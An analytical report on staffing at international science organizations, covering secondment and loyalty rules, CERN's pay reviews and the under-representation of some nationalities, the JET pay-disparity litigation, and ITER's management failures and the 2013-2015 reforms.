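Borrowing staff has worked best at CERN for temporary peaks in demand. Before the LHC could start, CERN had to cool and test more than 1,700 superconducting magnet assemblies, working around the clock for several years. Indian institutes lent it around a hundred engineers and technicians, most of them for about a year. CERN had no permanent need for so many testers, and the visitors went home with experience of cryogenic equipment. Because the tests followed written procedures, they needed care more than exceptional talent, and a lender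 could send competent, average engineers without harming the project.

The European Commission borrows civil servants, whom it calls seconded national experts. It has had around a thousand at a time, compared with more than 30,000 staff of its own. The experts' employers keep paying their salaries, and the Commission normally adds a daily allowance. Its 2008 rules limit a loan to four years, or six in exceptional cases. The experts assist the Commission's officials and may not hold management posts. Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency for ITER, has similar rules. It also provided for "cost-free" experts, whose employers bear the whole expense (Fusion for Energy, 2007).

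Governments have a clearer reason to lend good people to the Commission than to a laboratory. An able official from the Danish environment ministry can spend three years helping to draft a directive, then return with contacts and detailed knowledge of how the law was made. The better the official, the more influence and knowledge the ministry gains. But the ministry also needs its best officials at home to negotiate on the directive, and the Commission bars seconded staff from management posts, which makes the loan less attractive to senior officials.

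### Loyalty to two employers

Under all these arrangements, lent staff may not take orders from their home institutions. ITER's staff regulations require all staff, including those on secondment, to work "with the interests of the ITER Organization only in view". Associates promise not to seek or accept instructions about their work from any outside authority, even after they leave. The *Statutes of the Joint Undertaking* (2020), which govern a European partnership body, likewise require seconded staff to act "with complete independence" under its executive director.

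A rule against instructions from the home institution does not remove a lent employee's incentive to please it, because it pays the salary and will decide on the next promotion. An associate from a domestic agency might have to judge whether a component made under that agency's contract meets the specification, which is difficult even without instructions. A direct employee of the same nationality faces less pressure from home but is not fully independent of it. Under ITER's 2012 regulations, a member could ask to consult the director-general before he renewed the contract of one of its nationals.

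The lender can also take people back. The European fusion laboratories that shared the Joint European Torus lent staff to one another under an arrangement called EFDA. The rules in EFDA (2007) allowed recalls, but a laboratory that recalled someone temporarily had to pay the travel and subsistence costs. A longer recall needed special approval, and the allowance stopped while the person was away. There had earlier been a long dispute at the torus over the pay of staff on loan from a British employer.

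In 1983, Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the United Nations secretariat, asked for asylum in the United States. His supervisors thought highly of his work and wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract expire at the end of the year. Its administrative tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no ground to overturn the tribunal's judgment.

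Open conflicts of this kind are rare, so political scientists have asked lent officials about their everyday loyalties. For *The Compound Machinery of Government* (2008), Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol surveyed 71 seconded national experts at the Commission and interviewed 22 others. The experts said they were guided mainly by their department, their professional expertise and the Commission as a whole, and much less by their home governments.

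The result is plausible, since people tend to take on the concerns of the office where they work. But it relies on the experts' own accounts, and they knew that the rules forbade them to act for their governments. Those who answered may also have been more committed than those who did not. The study measured the experts' loyalty but not the quality of their work.

A stronger test would compare decisions. At ITER, for example, an auditor could check whether engineers on loan from a domestic agency accept that agency's components more often than staff engineers do when the parts are of similar quality. The inspection records should exist, since a nuclear installation in France must document its quality checks.

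## Pay, tax status and job security

The home institute sets the pay of a Project Associate at ITER. For its own employees, an intergovernmental laboratory needs a single pay scale that appeals to engineers in both Oslo and Athens, although salaries in those cities are very different.

### How the laboratories set salaries

Most international organizations follow the Noblemaire principle, named after the French politician who chaired a League of Nations committee on staff pay around 1920. It requires them to pay professional staff enough to attract people from every member state, including the one with the highest salaries. Staff in the same grade share a pay scale whatever their nationality, so salaries in the best-paying country set the standard for a Greek recruit as well as a Swiss one.

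A second rule, the Flemming principle, covers support staff, who come mostly from the surrounding area. It holds that their conditions should be among the best that local employers offer. According to Evrard's (2025) seminar for the staff association, *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, CERN applies the Flemming principle to the lowest three of its ten grades and the Noblemaire principle to the other seven. CERN compares salaries in the lower grades with those of employers near Geneva. For the higher grades, the OECD collects figures from employers in the member states with the most competitive pay.

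A single pay scale that is just high enough to attract Swiss engineers offers Greek engineers a very large rise. Such a scale makes it possible to recruit from every member state, but it tends to draw far more applicants from some states than from others.

Staff at all three laboratories pay no national income tax on their salaries. If France taxed the salaries of ITER's staff, part of the money that Japan and India contribute would go to the French treasury. International organizations usually deduct an internal tax instead and keep the proceeds. According to the ITER Organization, internal tax made up about a fifth of its labour costs in 2025. Net pay, including allowances, averaged about €107,000 per staff member.

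The tax exemption makes salaries hard to compare, because CERN's must be compared with other employers' pay after tax. CERN's vacancy notice *Research Fellowship (Experimental Physics)* (2026) offered 7,004 to 7,425 francs a month tax free, typically for two years. A postdoctoral researcher at a German university takes home perhaps half as much, though rents around Geneva are much higher. The exemption may be worth less to Americans at ITER, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

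On top of salary, CERN pays allowances for spouses and children, covers school fees up to a ceiling and helps with the cost of moving in. ITER spent an average of €11,849 on each household removal in 2025. Such benefits matter a good deal at ITER, where 78 per cent of staff have at least one dependent child.

CERN also adjusts its salaries every year. The formula combines the change in Geneva's cost of living with the average change in the real net salaries of civil servants in Switzerland and in the member states that pay more than 2 per cent of CERN's budget. The formula produced a rise of 1.21 per cent for 2025, according to CERN's *Annual adjustments to financial benefits with effect from 1 January 2025* (2024), and a provisional 1 per cent for 2026.

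This formula protects purchasing power, but it does not follow pay in the market where CERN recruits most of its engineers. If pay grows faster in industry than in the civil service, CERN's salaries fall behind a little each year, and only the five-yearly review can correct the gap.

### The gap with Swiss industry

The last three reviews all found that Swiss high-technology firms paid more than CERN, on average by 41 per cent in the 2010 review, 31 per cent in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2021. CERN did not close the gap after any of them. In 2010 it raised the upper part of the salary scale by 4 per cent and the middle by 2 per cent, to make up for higher health insurance contributions, and left the lower part unchanged. It did not raise the scale after the later two reviews.

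The gap may not have shrunk as much as these figures suggest. *CERN's Five-Yearly Review*, by the CERN Staff Association, acknowledges that changes in the method of comparison probably accounted for much of the fall. The pay gap between CERN engineers and those at Zurich firms may have been well above 9 per cent in 2021, or the earlier gap may have been below 41 per cent.

The council does not have to close a gap. The survey results only guide the director-general's proposal, and the council may consider the budget when it decides. The 2010 review added an explicit affordability clause to the rules. Raising the salary scale is expensive because the increase recurs every year and also raises future pensions, and the delegates who vote on it represent the governments that will pay.

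Other parts of the package became less generous over the same period. People who joined CERN from 2012 on must work until 67 for a full pension, and a career structure introduced in 2016 slowed yearly advancement. Two colleagues in the same grade who were recruited fifteen years apart can therefore have quite different prospects. Staff challenged the 2005, 2015 and 2021 reviews at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, where the last case was still open in November 2025.

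The association, which represents employees who would gain from a pay rise, blames the reviews for a gradual loss of competitiveness. Its comparison with Swiss industry follows the Noblemaire principle, but sets a high standard because Swiss engineers earn far more than German or British engineers. A salary scale 9 per cent below Swiss industry, and free of income tax, probably still offers most recruits from Germany or Britain a substantial rise.

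### What the 2027 review has found so far

The next review began in 2026 and has not produced a new figure for the salary gap. *Report by the Chair of TREF, Sarah Verth, to the Finance Committee* (Verth, 2026) describes four background reports that CERN's head of human resources presented to the member states in March. They cover CERN's main recruitment markets for staff, its recruitment and retention, the method for collecting salary data, and the institutes whose stipends CERN will compare with its own.

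CERN's management proposed a wider review than the rules require. Every review must cover basic salaries, stipends and subsistence allowances. The management also wanted to examine benefits for expatriates and families, working arrangements, contract policy and the career structure. The last two reviews did not cover contract policy. The council approved the list in June, according to CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026).

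CERN's council extended parental leave from 1 July 2026, outside the review, so that parents would not have to wait two more years. Staff on limited-duration contracts who take maternity leave now also have their contracts extended by six months. Without those extra months, a scientist who has a child during a five-year contract would have less time to earn an indefinite post. Verth welcomed the change in her *Report by the Chair of TREF* for June 2026 but called the new terms relatively conservative compared with those of some member states.

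The CERN Staff Association prepared for the negotiations with its own survey, run by a team at the University of Geneva. *CERN Five-Yearly Review Survey* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of staff members took part. Of these, 74.3 per cent believed that CERN has difficulty attracting highly skilled people from all its member states, and 73 per cent linked contract policy to greater job insecurity. Some 86 per cent wanted CERN to open posts earlier so that departing staff could pass on knowledge to their successors. About 80 per cent still enjoyed their work.

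The 74.3 per cent figure measures opinion among people who did come to CERN. They have seen colleagues search for candidates, so their view has some value, but most have probably not sat on enough selection boards to compare nationalities. They also knew that a pay review was about to start.

CERN's recruitment figures look much better. Verth noted that applications for staff posts remain high and that the graduate and student programmes attract record numbers. These figures are compatible with the survey, which asked about people "from all member states". A post can attract many applicants but no strong ones from a particular country, such as Norway.

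### Recruitment and retention compared

The table shows the three laboratories' recruitment and retention figures, which come from different years. A dash means there seems to be no public figure.

| Measure | CERN | ITER | EMBL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications per post | 100 applicants per staff vacancy (2025) | 58 applications per newcomer (2025) | 60 applicants per doctoral place (2025); – for staff |
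| Refused offers | Tabulated by nationality (2019) | – | – |
| Resignations a year | Under 2% | – | – |
| Turnover a year, all departures | 4.6% of staff (2019) | 5.5% of staff (2025) | About 20% of skilled and trained personnel |
| Average age of staff | 45.4 (2019) | 47.7 (2025) | – |
| Indefinite contracts | 65% of staff (2025) | Normally none; contracts run for up to five years and can be renewed | Few, because of the nine-year limit |

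ITER received 58 applications per newcomer, up from 41 the year before. Comparing this ratio with CERN's overstates ITER's appeal, because CERN counts people instead of applications. ITER also recruits from a much smaller pool. Many kinds of engineer can work on a particle accelerator's cooling or software, but few people have ever assembled part of a tokamak.

CERN's *Personnel statistics 2019* includes a table of refused offers by nationality, which helps test whether pay puts off people from rich countries. If it does, Germans and Danes should turn down offers more often than Greeks and Portuguese. The table does not count people who never applied.

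Evrard put CERN's resignation rate at under 2 per cent and added that it had risen in recent years. That figure includes departures by mutual agreement, which may explain why it is higher than the rate implied by the 17 departures for work or family reasons in 2019. Even so, CERN keeps nearly everyone it wants to keep. ITER's 5.5 per cent covers all departures, so it does not show that staff are less content there than at CERN.

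People may also stay because leaving is hard. Evrard summarized a survey of nationals from under-represented countries, in which respondents complained that jobs at CERN were so specialized that it was hard to return to industry. A tax-free salary, help with school fees and a pension that grows with service also make it harder to leave, especially for a parent of teenagers. These benefits probably do more to keep staff than to attract them, because a 30-year-old outsider gives little thought to a pension.

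ITER reports that its average age rose by 1.4 years during 2025. Existing staff growing older explains at most one year of that, so newcomers would have had to be eight or nine years older than the people they replaced to explain the rest. That seems unlikely, and a change in how ITER calculates the average is a more probable cause. Whatever the cause, ITER has two staff members under 30 and 109 who are 60 or over, so it will soon need to replace many of the engineers who know the machine best.

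The three organizations' contract systems differ more than their turnover rates. Almost no ITER staff have permanent posts, while two-thirds of CERN's do, yet staff leave both at about the same rate. Contract renewal seems to give ITER's engineers enough security. A time limit that everyone expects the employer to enforce, as at EMBL, affects who stays much more than a temporary contract that is usually renewed.

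### Whether pay explains who is missing at CERN

Most of the countries with less than their share of CERN staff are rich, while Greece and Portugal, where salaries are much lower, have more than their share. Pay looks like the obvious explanation.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Contributions follow national income, so a rich country pays more per inhabitant and needs more staff per inhabitant to reach a balanced coefficient. If *s* is the number of CERN staff per inhabitant and *y* is income per inhabitant, then roughly

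return coefficient ∝ s ÷ y

Norway and Germany have the same coefficient, but Norway's income per inhabitant is about 1.6 times as high, so Norwegians are about 1.6 times as likely as Germans to work at CERN. The table makes the same correction for other countries, using approximate national incomes at market exchange rates and Evrard's coefficients for 2024.

| Country | Income per inhabitant (Germany = 1) | Return coefficient | Staff per inhabitant (Germany = 1) |
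|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.9 | 2.08 | 13 |
| Norway | 1.6 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Austria | 1.0 | 0.99 | 3.3 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| United Kingdom | 0.9 | 0.49 | 1.5 |
| France | 0.8 | 2.72 | 7 |
| Italy | 0.7 | 1.28 | 3.0 |
| Czechia | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Greece | 0.4 | 2.61 | 3.5 |
| Hungary | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |

Pay does not seem to be the main reason some nationalities are more likely than others to work at CERN. CERN offers Czechs and Hungarians several times what most employers at home do, yet they are slightly less likely than Germans to work there and about a quarter as likely as Greeks. Slovenia's coefficient was lower still, at 0.20, though it was only an associate member in 2024 and CERN limits how many people it hires from associate states. Austrians earn about as much as Germans but are three times as likely to be on the staff.

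National income is only a rough guide to engineers' pay. A good programmer's salary in Prague may be much closer to a German one than the table implies, which would make the Czech case slightly weaker evidence against the pay explanation. Austria and Greece would still be hard to explain by pay.

Changes over time do not support the explanation either. Evrard tracked the combined share of staff from Czechia, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It fell from 26.8 per cent in 1999 to 22.5 per cent in 2010 and 19.1 per cent in 2021. The steepest drop, from 27.3 to 23.7 per cent, came between 2002 and 2006, even though the reviews of 2000 and 2005 were, according to the staff association, the ones that improved the package. However, the share depends on who retires as well as who arrives, so it responds slowly to changes in pay.

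When CERN moved from its old fellowships to the Graduate Programme, it cut the stipends of early-career graduates by about 10 per cent. Applications to the programme have since reached record levels. The pay cut may still have deterred some applicants, because CERN also reorganized and advertised the scheme, which could have increased applications.

Proximity to Geneva explains the large French and Swiss shares, and perhaps some of the Italian share, but little else. Athens, for example, is more than twice as far from Geneva as Prague.

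Language explains the differences in national representation somewhat better. Portuguese, Spanish and Italian speakers learn French quickly, while Germans, Czechs, Hungarians and Scandinavians find it harder. Romania is an exception, with a coefficient of only 0.69 even though Romanian is close to French. Greece is also an exception, because it is well represented although Greek is not close to French. After CERN stopped requiring both French and English on arrival, as part of conscious hiring, applications from several under-represented countries rose, but CERN was also advertising more widely in those countries.

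The contract may matter most. An engineer who leaves a permanent job for a five-year contract at CERN gives up security for a chance of an indefinite post. Someone whose alternatives at home are short contracts or unemployment gives up much less. In 2024 unemployment was around 10 per cent in Greece, about 3.5 per cent in Germany and below 3 per cent in Czechia. Unemployment can explain the numbers of both Czechs and Germans at CERN, which pay cannot. Sweden and Poland fit badly, since Sweden has high unemployment but few people at CERN, and Poland has low unemployment but many.

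The answers from nationals in Evrard's survey support several of these explanations. Respondents listed salary both among CERN's attractions and among the things it should improve. Some asked whether it still made sense to apply for a temporary post after 35, and others wanted more help with relocation and housing. They also mentioned enjoyable colleagues and social clubs, which suggests that most of them already worked at CERN. The survey is therefore better evidence of what nearly deterred people who joined than of what kept others from joining.

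Graduates, who do not yet have staff posts, are more critical of contracts. In the CERN Staff Association's *CERN Five-Yearly Review Survey* (2026) article on graduates, 82 per cent of those who answered thought contract policy made CERN less attractive.

Families also weigh pay and job security together. Suppose an engineer in Munich takes home 100 units, a partner takes home 60, and CERN offers the engineer 150. The engineer's pay rises by half, but the household's income falls from 160 to 150 until the partner finds work, and the couple has to pay Geneva rents. If the CERN contract then ends after five years, both have to look for jobs again. A modest increase in salary would do little to persuade this couple, but a job for the partner or an earlier decision on an indefinite contract could.

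On this evidence, pay is probably a secondary cause of under-representation. Raising pay for everyone would also be a poor way to correct the imbalance, because higher salaries would attract more Greeks and Portuguese as well as more Germans. A better argument for a general rise is that it might improve staff quality, particularly in fields such as software, where private firms compete hardest.

### Two pay systems at the Joint European Torus

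CERN's engineers compare their pay with that of people in other organizations, while engineers at the Joint European Torus (JET), the fusion experiment at Culham near Oxford, could compare theirs with that of colleagues working alongside them.

The European Community set up a joint undertaking in 1978 to build and run JET. Under its statutes, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which hosted the project, supplied staff who remained its employees, on British public-sector salaries. Laboratories in the other countries supplied staff whom Euratom employed on temporary contracts, with European salaries, exemption from national tax and allowances for living abroad. The two groups did similar work in the same teams, but the Euratom staff took home roughly twice as much.

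The founders had practical reasons for this. Scientists from Germany or Italy had to move their families to England and needed an incentive. The Authority also ran its own fusion laboratory on the same site and would have struggled to keep its staff if a transfer to JET doubled their pay. Staff from both groups were supposed to return to their old employers when the project ended.

Some of the British staff asked the Commission to employ them on the same terms as their colleagues. When it refused, they went to the European Court of Justice. The court ruled against them in January 1987. It accepted that the statutes treated the two groups differently but found that the Authority's special position as host justified the difference.

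The project lasted much longer than its founders had planned, and the arguments for two systems weakened. Staff brought new cases, and in December 1996 the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's refusals to employ them. It held that circumstances had changed so much since 1987 that the difference in treatment no longer had an objective justification.

The litigation continued after the organization closed. In October 2004 the court ordered the Commission to compensate a further group of former workers, some of whom had come to JET through contracting firms, for what they would have earned as temporary servants. It fixed the amounts in July 2007 but limited how far back the claims could reach. The courts later dismissed other former workers' claims because they had waited too long, in judgments that came some thirty years after the pay question arose in the early 1980s.

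JET did excellent work despite the quarrel. In 1991 it became the first tokamak to release substantial power from deuterium and tritium, the fuel that a fusion power station would use. In 1997, less than a year after the staff won their case, it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, a record for a tokamak. Scientists who wanted to work on fusion at this scale had few alternatives in Europe, which gave them a strong reason to put up with the pay.

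These results do not show that the unequal pay was harmless. Nobody seems to have counted the British engineers who left or declined to join, and a team on fair terms might have reached the same results sooner. The dispute also distracted managers and staff for most of the project's life. Resentment was probably worst among the people JET relied on to operate the machine, since many of them were British.

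The joint undertaking ended in December 1999. From 2000 the Authority ran the machine under a contract, with its own employees on its own pay scale. Scientists from other European laboratories came for experiments but remained employees of their home institutes. The 1996 judgment had made the old arrangement more expensive, which was one of the reasons for the change. The new arrangement was much closer to CERN's division between operating staff and visiting users.

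ITER put its direct employees on a single pay scale. Its Project Associates work beside people who earn more, as JET's British staff did, but an Indian engineer on loan to ITER usually receives far more than colleagues at home in Gujarat. JET's British staff were already at home and received little or no extra pay for transferring.

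## ITER to 2015: divided authority and the 2013 management assessment

ITER's single pay scale helped it avoid a quarrel like the one at JET, but its engineers had little control over the machine they were hired to build. When the project began in earnest in 2006, its members expected to finish in 2016. By early 2014 the official date was 2020, few people believed it, and the estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to Science (2014). An outside assessment had just found serious problems with the project's leadership, management and governance. Such problems can come from hiring the wrong people, or from giving capable people a job that nobody could do well.

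### Seven domestic agencies and a central team

ITER's members provide only about a tenth of the construction resources in cash and the rest in kind, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Every member wanted its own firms to learn how to make parts for a fusion reactor, so the founders divided the work into about 140 packages and distributed them according to each member's industrial capacity and share of the cost.

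The members' domestic agencies, which deliver the packages, are legally independent of the ITER Organization and have their own staff and budgets. Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, answers for its spending to a governing board, the Council of the European Union, and the European Parliament. It had 410 staff in November 2015. The ITER Organization had 565 in mid-2014, according to *Turmoil at ITER continues* (Physics Today, 2014).

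For each package, engineers at the ITER Organization write the technical specification and sign a procurement arrangement with the agency. The agency invites firms to bid, chooses one and pays it. The firm makes the part, and the ITER Organization has to fit it to parts from other members. The ITER Organization also answers to the French nuclear regulator for the finished machine.

The people who decided what a part should be like were therefore not the people who paid for it. Until 2015 there was no adequate way for the ITER Organization to compensate an agency when a design change raised its costs. Fusion for Energy had an interest in complaining about this, since it was the agency with the largest bills, but a simple model supports its complaint. Suppose a change costs one agency *c* and saves the whole project *b*, and that the members share the saving in proportion to their contributions.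 If the agency's member pays a share *s* of the project, it gains

*sb* − *c*

The agency should accept the change only if it saves the project more than 1/*s* times what it costs the agency. For a member that pays 9.1 per cent, the saving has to be more than about eleven times the cost. If a change would cost South Korea's agency €2 million and save the project €10 million, Korea's share of the saving would be about €0.9 million, so its agency has a reason to refuse. The ITER Organization pays nothing for the change, so it has a reason to ask for any improvement, however expensive.

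Real agencies also care about their reputations and want the machine to work, so they accept many changes that they would refuse under the model. But the model explains why discussions between well-meaning engineers so often became arguments about money.

### The vacuum vessel

Nine sectors, each of about 500 tons, make up the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the hot gas, and they have to fit together almost perfectly. Stefano Chiocchio, who led the team that checked whether ITER's parts would fit, thought that a single manufacturer should build all nine, as Khatchadourian (2014), in *A Star in a Bottle*, reported in the New Yorker. The members instead gave seven sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. (Korea made four in the end, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Korean Fusion Day*.)

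Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in March 2015, described the consequences in *Nature* that year. He said the two suppliers used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, and each had to make its own test pieces and prove its own quality checks. A change to the vessel forced changes to other components, so the ITER Organization, the agencies and their suppliers argued almost endlessly. He put the cost of these exchanges at tens of millions of euros.

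In one dispute, the design called for certain features of the vessel to be welded on, but the Europeans chose bolts, which are cheaper. The director-general had strong authority on paper, because his organization validated the design and controlled the quality of the parts. But he had not chosen the European contractor and could not give it orders or move the work to Korea. He also had no fund to cover the extra cost of welding.

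He could appeal to the council, but so could the agency. According to Science, agencies in a conflict sometimes went behind the central managers' backs and put pressure on them through their delegates. Council decisions had to be unanimous, so a single member could stop it from settling a dispute. Chiocchio's engineers had, in Khatchadourian's words, "little more than the power of persuasion" to make sure that the vessel was whole.

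The French regulator, an outside authority, was better able to overrule an agency. Fusion for Energy wanted to save money by making the concrete slab under the tokamak half as thick as the design specified, and the regulator decided that this was unsafe. ITER's engineers designed a structure to spread the weight, and Chiocchio then spent six months finding space for it among parts whose positions were already set. Work on the circular foundations stopped in June 2013 for eight months.

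Fusion for Energy gave a different account of the buildings. To save time, it had agreed to start work when the ITER Organization could supply data only for the first of eight floors. The ITER Organization promised the remaining data in stages, but missed the dates and kept requesting changes. Some of Fusion for Energy's work fell as much as 45 months behind.

The two accounts are compatible. Construction began before anyone had finished designing the machine that would go inside the building, so the engineers did not yet have the information to supply. The agency had to pay for the corrections.

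### How the members shared the senior posts

Members divided the senior posts as well as the work. Japan received the right to name the first director-general after it lost the competition for the site, and the partners later let it name the second as well. The first, Kaname Ikeda, was a civil servant and nuclear engineer. His chief deputy, Norbert Holtkamp, had worked on particle accelerators. Both left in 2010, when Osamu Motojima, a Japanese plasma physicist, became director-general.

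Each member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran one large technical or administrative department. According to Bigot, the deputies also acted as official representatives of their countries. This second role could conflict with ITER's staff regulations, which required everyone to work only in the organization's interests.

The arrangement also tied the number of deputies to the number of members rather than to the work to be done. Robert Iotti, an American engineer who chaired the council from January 2014, told Science that the members had built in such inefficiencies with full consent.

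Motojima and Iotti disagreed about how much the rules restricted appointments. Motojima told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best-qualified person to a key post regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Each had a reason to defend himself, since Motojima was about to lose his job and Iotti led the council whose members applied the pressure, but neither denied that the pressure existed.

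### How Madia's team assessed ITER

ITER's agreement requires an independent review of its management every two years. An American firm, Madia & Associates, carried out the third review in mid-2013. William Madia had directed two American national laboratories, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest. According to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014), he worked with Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley, and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of the US Department of Energy.

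All three reviewers were American, and some members of the US Congress wanted the country to leave the project. That could have made the reviewers harsher, but an Indian team had raised many of the same issues in 2011. Their background is more likely to have influenced the remedies they proposed, which resemble the way American laboratories manage large construction projects.

Their report made 11 recommendations, which included:

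- replacing Motojima as quickly as possible, and finding leaders with experience of managing large projects
- reducing the number of senior managers, including the removal of one whole level
- creating a "project culture"
- strengthening systems engineering, the work of making sure that all the parts function together
- instilling a nuclear safety culture
- drawing up a realistic schedule
- simplifying the ITER Organization's bureaucracy
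- aligning the interests of the central staff with those of the domestic agencies
- making the council act like a board of directors.

The reviewers called ITER's leaders weak and said they lacked a sense of urgency. They warned in their summary that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The organization's decision-making was poorly defined, and its staff did not think their own success depended on that of the agencies.

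The assessment's findings on project culture bear most directly on recruitment. Michel Claessens, once ITER's press contact, quotes them in his book on the project (Claessens 2020, *How to Manage Such a Complex Program*). According to the summary there, the ITER Organization's culture was more academic than that of a construction project. Long debates delayed progress, many of the best ideas went unheard, and nobody felt responsible for key decisions.

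This criticism concerns the kind of staff ITER had, or at least their habits, rather than their ability. A physicist who questions every assumption is valuable in a research institute but may delay someone who has a deadline for telling a factory where to put a pipe. ITER had recruited many people from fusion laboratories for work that was more like building a nuclear power station.

Madia's team wanted people to feel excitement "at every meeting and interaction" and suggested that industrial consultants measure the culture. A more practical finding was that the management was inflexible and top-heavy, partly because the nationalities of senior managers and staff had to reflect the members' shares of the funding. Hiring procedures also needed attention, and Motojima later listed them, along with design approvals, among the processes that ITER should revise.

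The council received the report at its meeting of 20 and 21 November 2013 and agreed with the findings, according to the ITER Organization's *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013). After its next session, it restricted the report to council members and a few senior managers. Iotti told *Science* that the council feared that, if the report leaked, people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement would see the project as a major failure.

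The restriction soon failed. Khatchadourian obtained the executive summary, and the New Yorker put it online in February 2014. The full report has never been officially published. Secrecy was also a poor way to change a culture in which good ideas went unheard, since most of the roughly 500 staff had no official access to the criticism.

### The council's response and Motojima's departure

Motojima first replied in December 2013, before the council had decided what to do. He presented his plans to an American fusion conference in slides that used much of the reviewers' language. In *Status Report of the ITER Project*, Motojima (2013) promised to cut the number of directorates by 30 per cent. Two chief engineers were already in post, and the project had begun to centralize construction management. He also asked the council for more authority. He acknowledged that in the year to August 2013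 the project had achieved only about 52 per cent of its planned reference milestones.

He had good reason to ask for more authority, but according to Khatchadourian he was unlikely to get it. The agencies would not hand over control until they had more confidence in the central organization, which could not become more effective without more control.

At an extraordinary session on 13 February 2014, the council unanimously approved reforms responding to all the recommendations, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (2014). The reforms were to cover the council and the domestic agencies as well as the central staff. But the council endorsed Motojima's reorganization only temporarily and asked him to justify it further, because it was not convinced that the reorganization was the final answer.

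Some of his changes made matters worse or had little effect. He dismissed the head of the magnet division, an outspoken and respected engineer who had worked on the project for 26 years. He also merged Chiocchio's team with other divisions, but Chiocchio told Khatchadourian that he was doing "exactly the same work" despite his new place in the hierarchy.

Similar criticism in 2011 had changed little, and Iotti said the difference in 2014 was the council's attitude. The threat of losing American money probably helped to change that attitude. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that funded the American contribution, had arranged to withhold about 12 per cent of it until ITER made meaningful progress on the recommendations. In April 2014 she threatened to remove the whole $150 million the government had requested for the next year.

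By June, Iotti was promising to cut the number of senior managers by at least half and to choose a new director-general by the end of the year. The new head would not have to be Japanese, which removed the most obvious national restriction on a single post at ITER.

Even so, the leadership change was slow. Bigot replaced Motojima in March 2015, some 16 months after the council had received the assessment and only about three months before Motojima's term was due to end.

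According to the ITER Organization, ITER also created an External Management Advisory Board to check whether it was carrying out the agreed actions. The board's chair, Jean Jacquinot, knew fusion well, but he also already knew Bigot, the next director-general. Jacquinot was scientific adviser to the head of the French atomic energy commission, the post Bigot held before he came to ITER.

### Bigot's action plan

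Bigot had represented France in its dealings with ITER since the beginning and had led the French commission for 12 years. He thought ITER's main problem was that nobody had clear authority over the entire project. He accepted the job on condition that the council give him that authority, and he submitted an action plan in January 2015, two months before his appointment.

Bigot's plan changed how people worked together without changing the treaty or the agencies' legal independence. The heads of the agencies and the central managers now met at least once a month as an executive project board, which could settle disputes without waiting for the council. Joint project teams took over specific parts of the machine. He wanted each team to have 20 to 50 members, chosen from the central staff and the agencies for their skills and experience. In July 2015 the first team, for buildings and power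 supplies, brought 64 people from Fusion for Energy and the ITER Organization together in one place.

The vacuum vessel also got a joint team, but Bigot could not reverse its division between Europe and Korea because that would have cost too much by then. The ITER Organization had signed 98 procurement arrangements by the end of 2013, covering 88.4 per cent of the value of all in-kind contributions, according to its *Annual Report 2013*. Although Bigot had more authority than his predecessors, they had already signed away most of the decisions on which he might have used it.

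The reserve fund was the reform that most directly addressed the quarrels over money. Bigot wanted all members to pay into it in proportion to their contributions, so that he could compensate an agency for a change. In the model used above, a member with a share *s* then pays *sc* for any change and gains *sb*, so its gain is

*s*(*b* − *c*)

Every member gains from this whenever the saving exceeds the cost. South Korea would pay about €0.18 million towards the €2 million change and save about €0.9 million. The fund's limited budget also gives central engineers a reason not to request changes that cost more than they save. But an agency that expects compensation may overstate its costs, and the central team cannot easily check what a contractor in another country should charge.

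Bigot thought such a fund should be about a fifth of fabrication costs, which would have been €600 million on the €3 billion of manufacturing contracts then under way. He had asked to control the money himself. According to Fusion for Energy, the executive project board decided how to spend it, so he shared this power with the agencies.

He used his existing power over the design more freely. In June 2015 he blocked any further changes that affected the buildings. During the rest of the year Fusion for Energy finished the design of three floors of the tokamak complex and approved the design of a fourth.

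Bigot also wanted agency staff to spend time at the ITER site and central staff to work at the agencies. There had been little contact before. In a video meeting he held with the four Asian agencies soon after he started, their employees saw one another's faces for the first time, more than eight years after their governments signed the agreement.

Fusion for Energy reported that its schedule performance index, which compares completed milestones with planned ones, rose from an average of 63 per cent in 2014 to 78 per cent in 2015. The rise is encouraging, but it may partly reflect a less demanding plan, because the agency had rescheduled some of its work that year. A new project schedule presented in November 2015 showed a substantial delay to ITER's first operation. The council approved only the schedule's milestones for 2016 and 2017 and asked for an independent review of the rest.

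### What caused the delays

The findings fall into four groups, although some problems belong in more than one.

| Cause | Problems it best explains | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The founding agreement | Suppliers that the centre could not instruct; no money for changes; a council that acted only unanimously | The members |
| National allocation of posts | A deputy for each member; too many managers; a choice of director-general limited to one country | The council |
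| Individual leadership | Lack of urgency; poor use of technical staff; dismissal of an experienced engineer | The director-general, or the council by replacing him |
| Technical difficulty | Unfinished designs; problems with new materials; parts that did not fit | Nobody entirely, though more design work before construction would have helped |

The founding agreement probably did the most damage. The strongest reason to think so is that a former project leader predicted the trouble long before. Paul-Henri Rebut, the French physicist who had designed JET, led ITER's design work until the United States had him removed in 1994. He then told Congress that the project's central organization had too little legal authority and independent funding. He also complained that council members cared more about winning work for their own countries than about the success of the design.

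Rebut was defending his record, and his refusal to document his designs had contributed to his removal. But he made these criticisms 12 years before the members signed the agreement, so they could not have been a reaction to Ikeda or Motojima.

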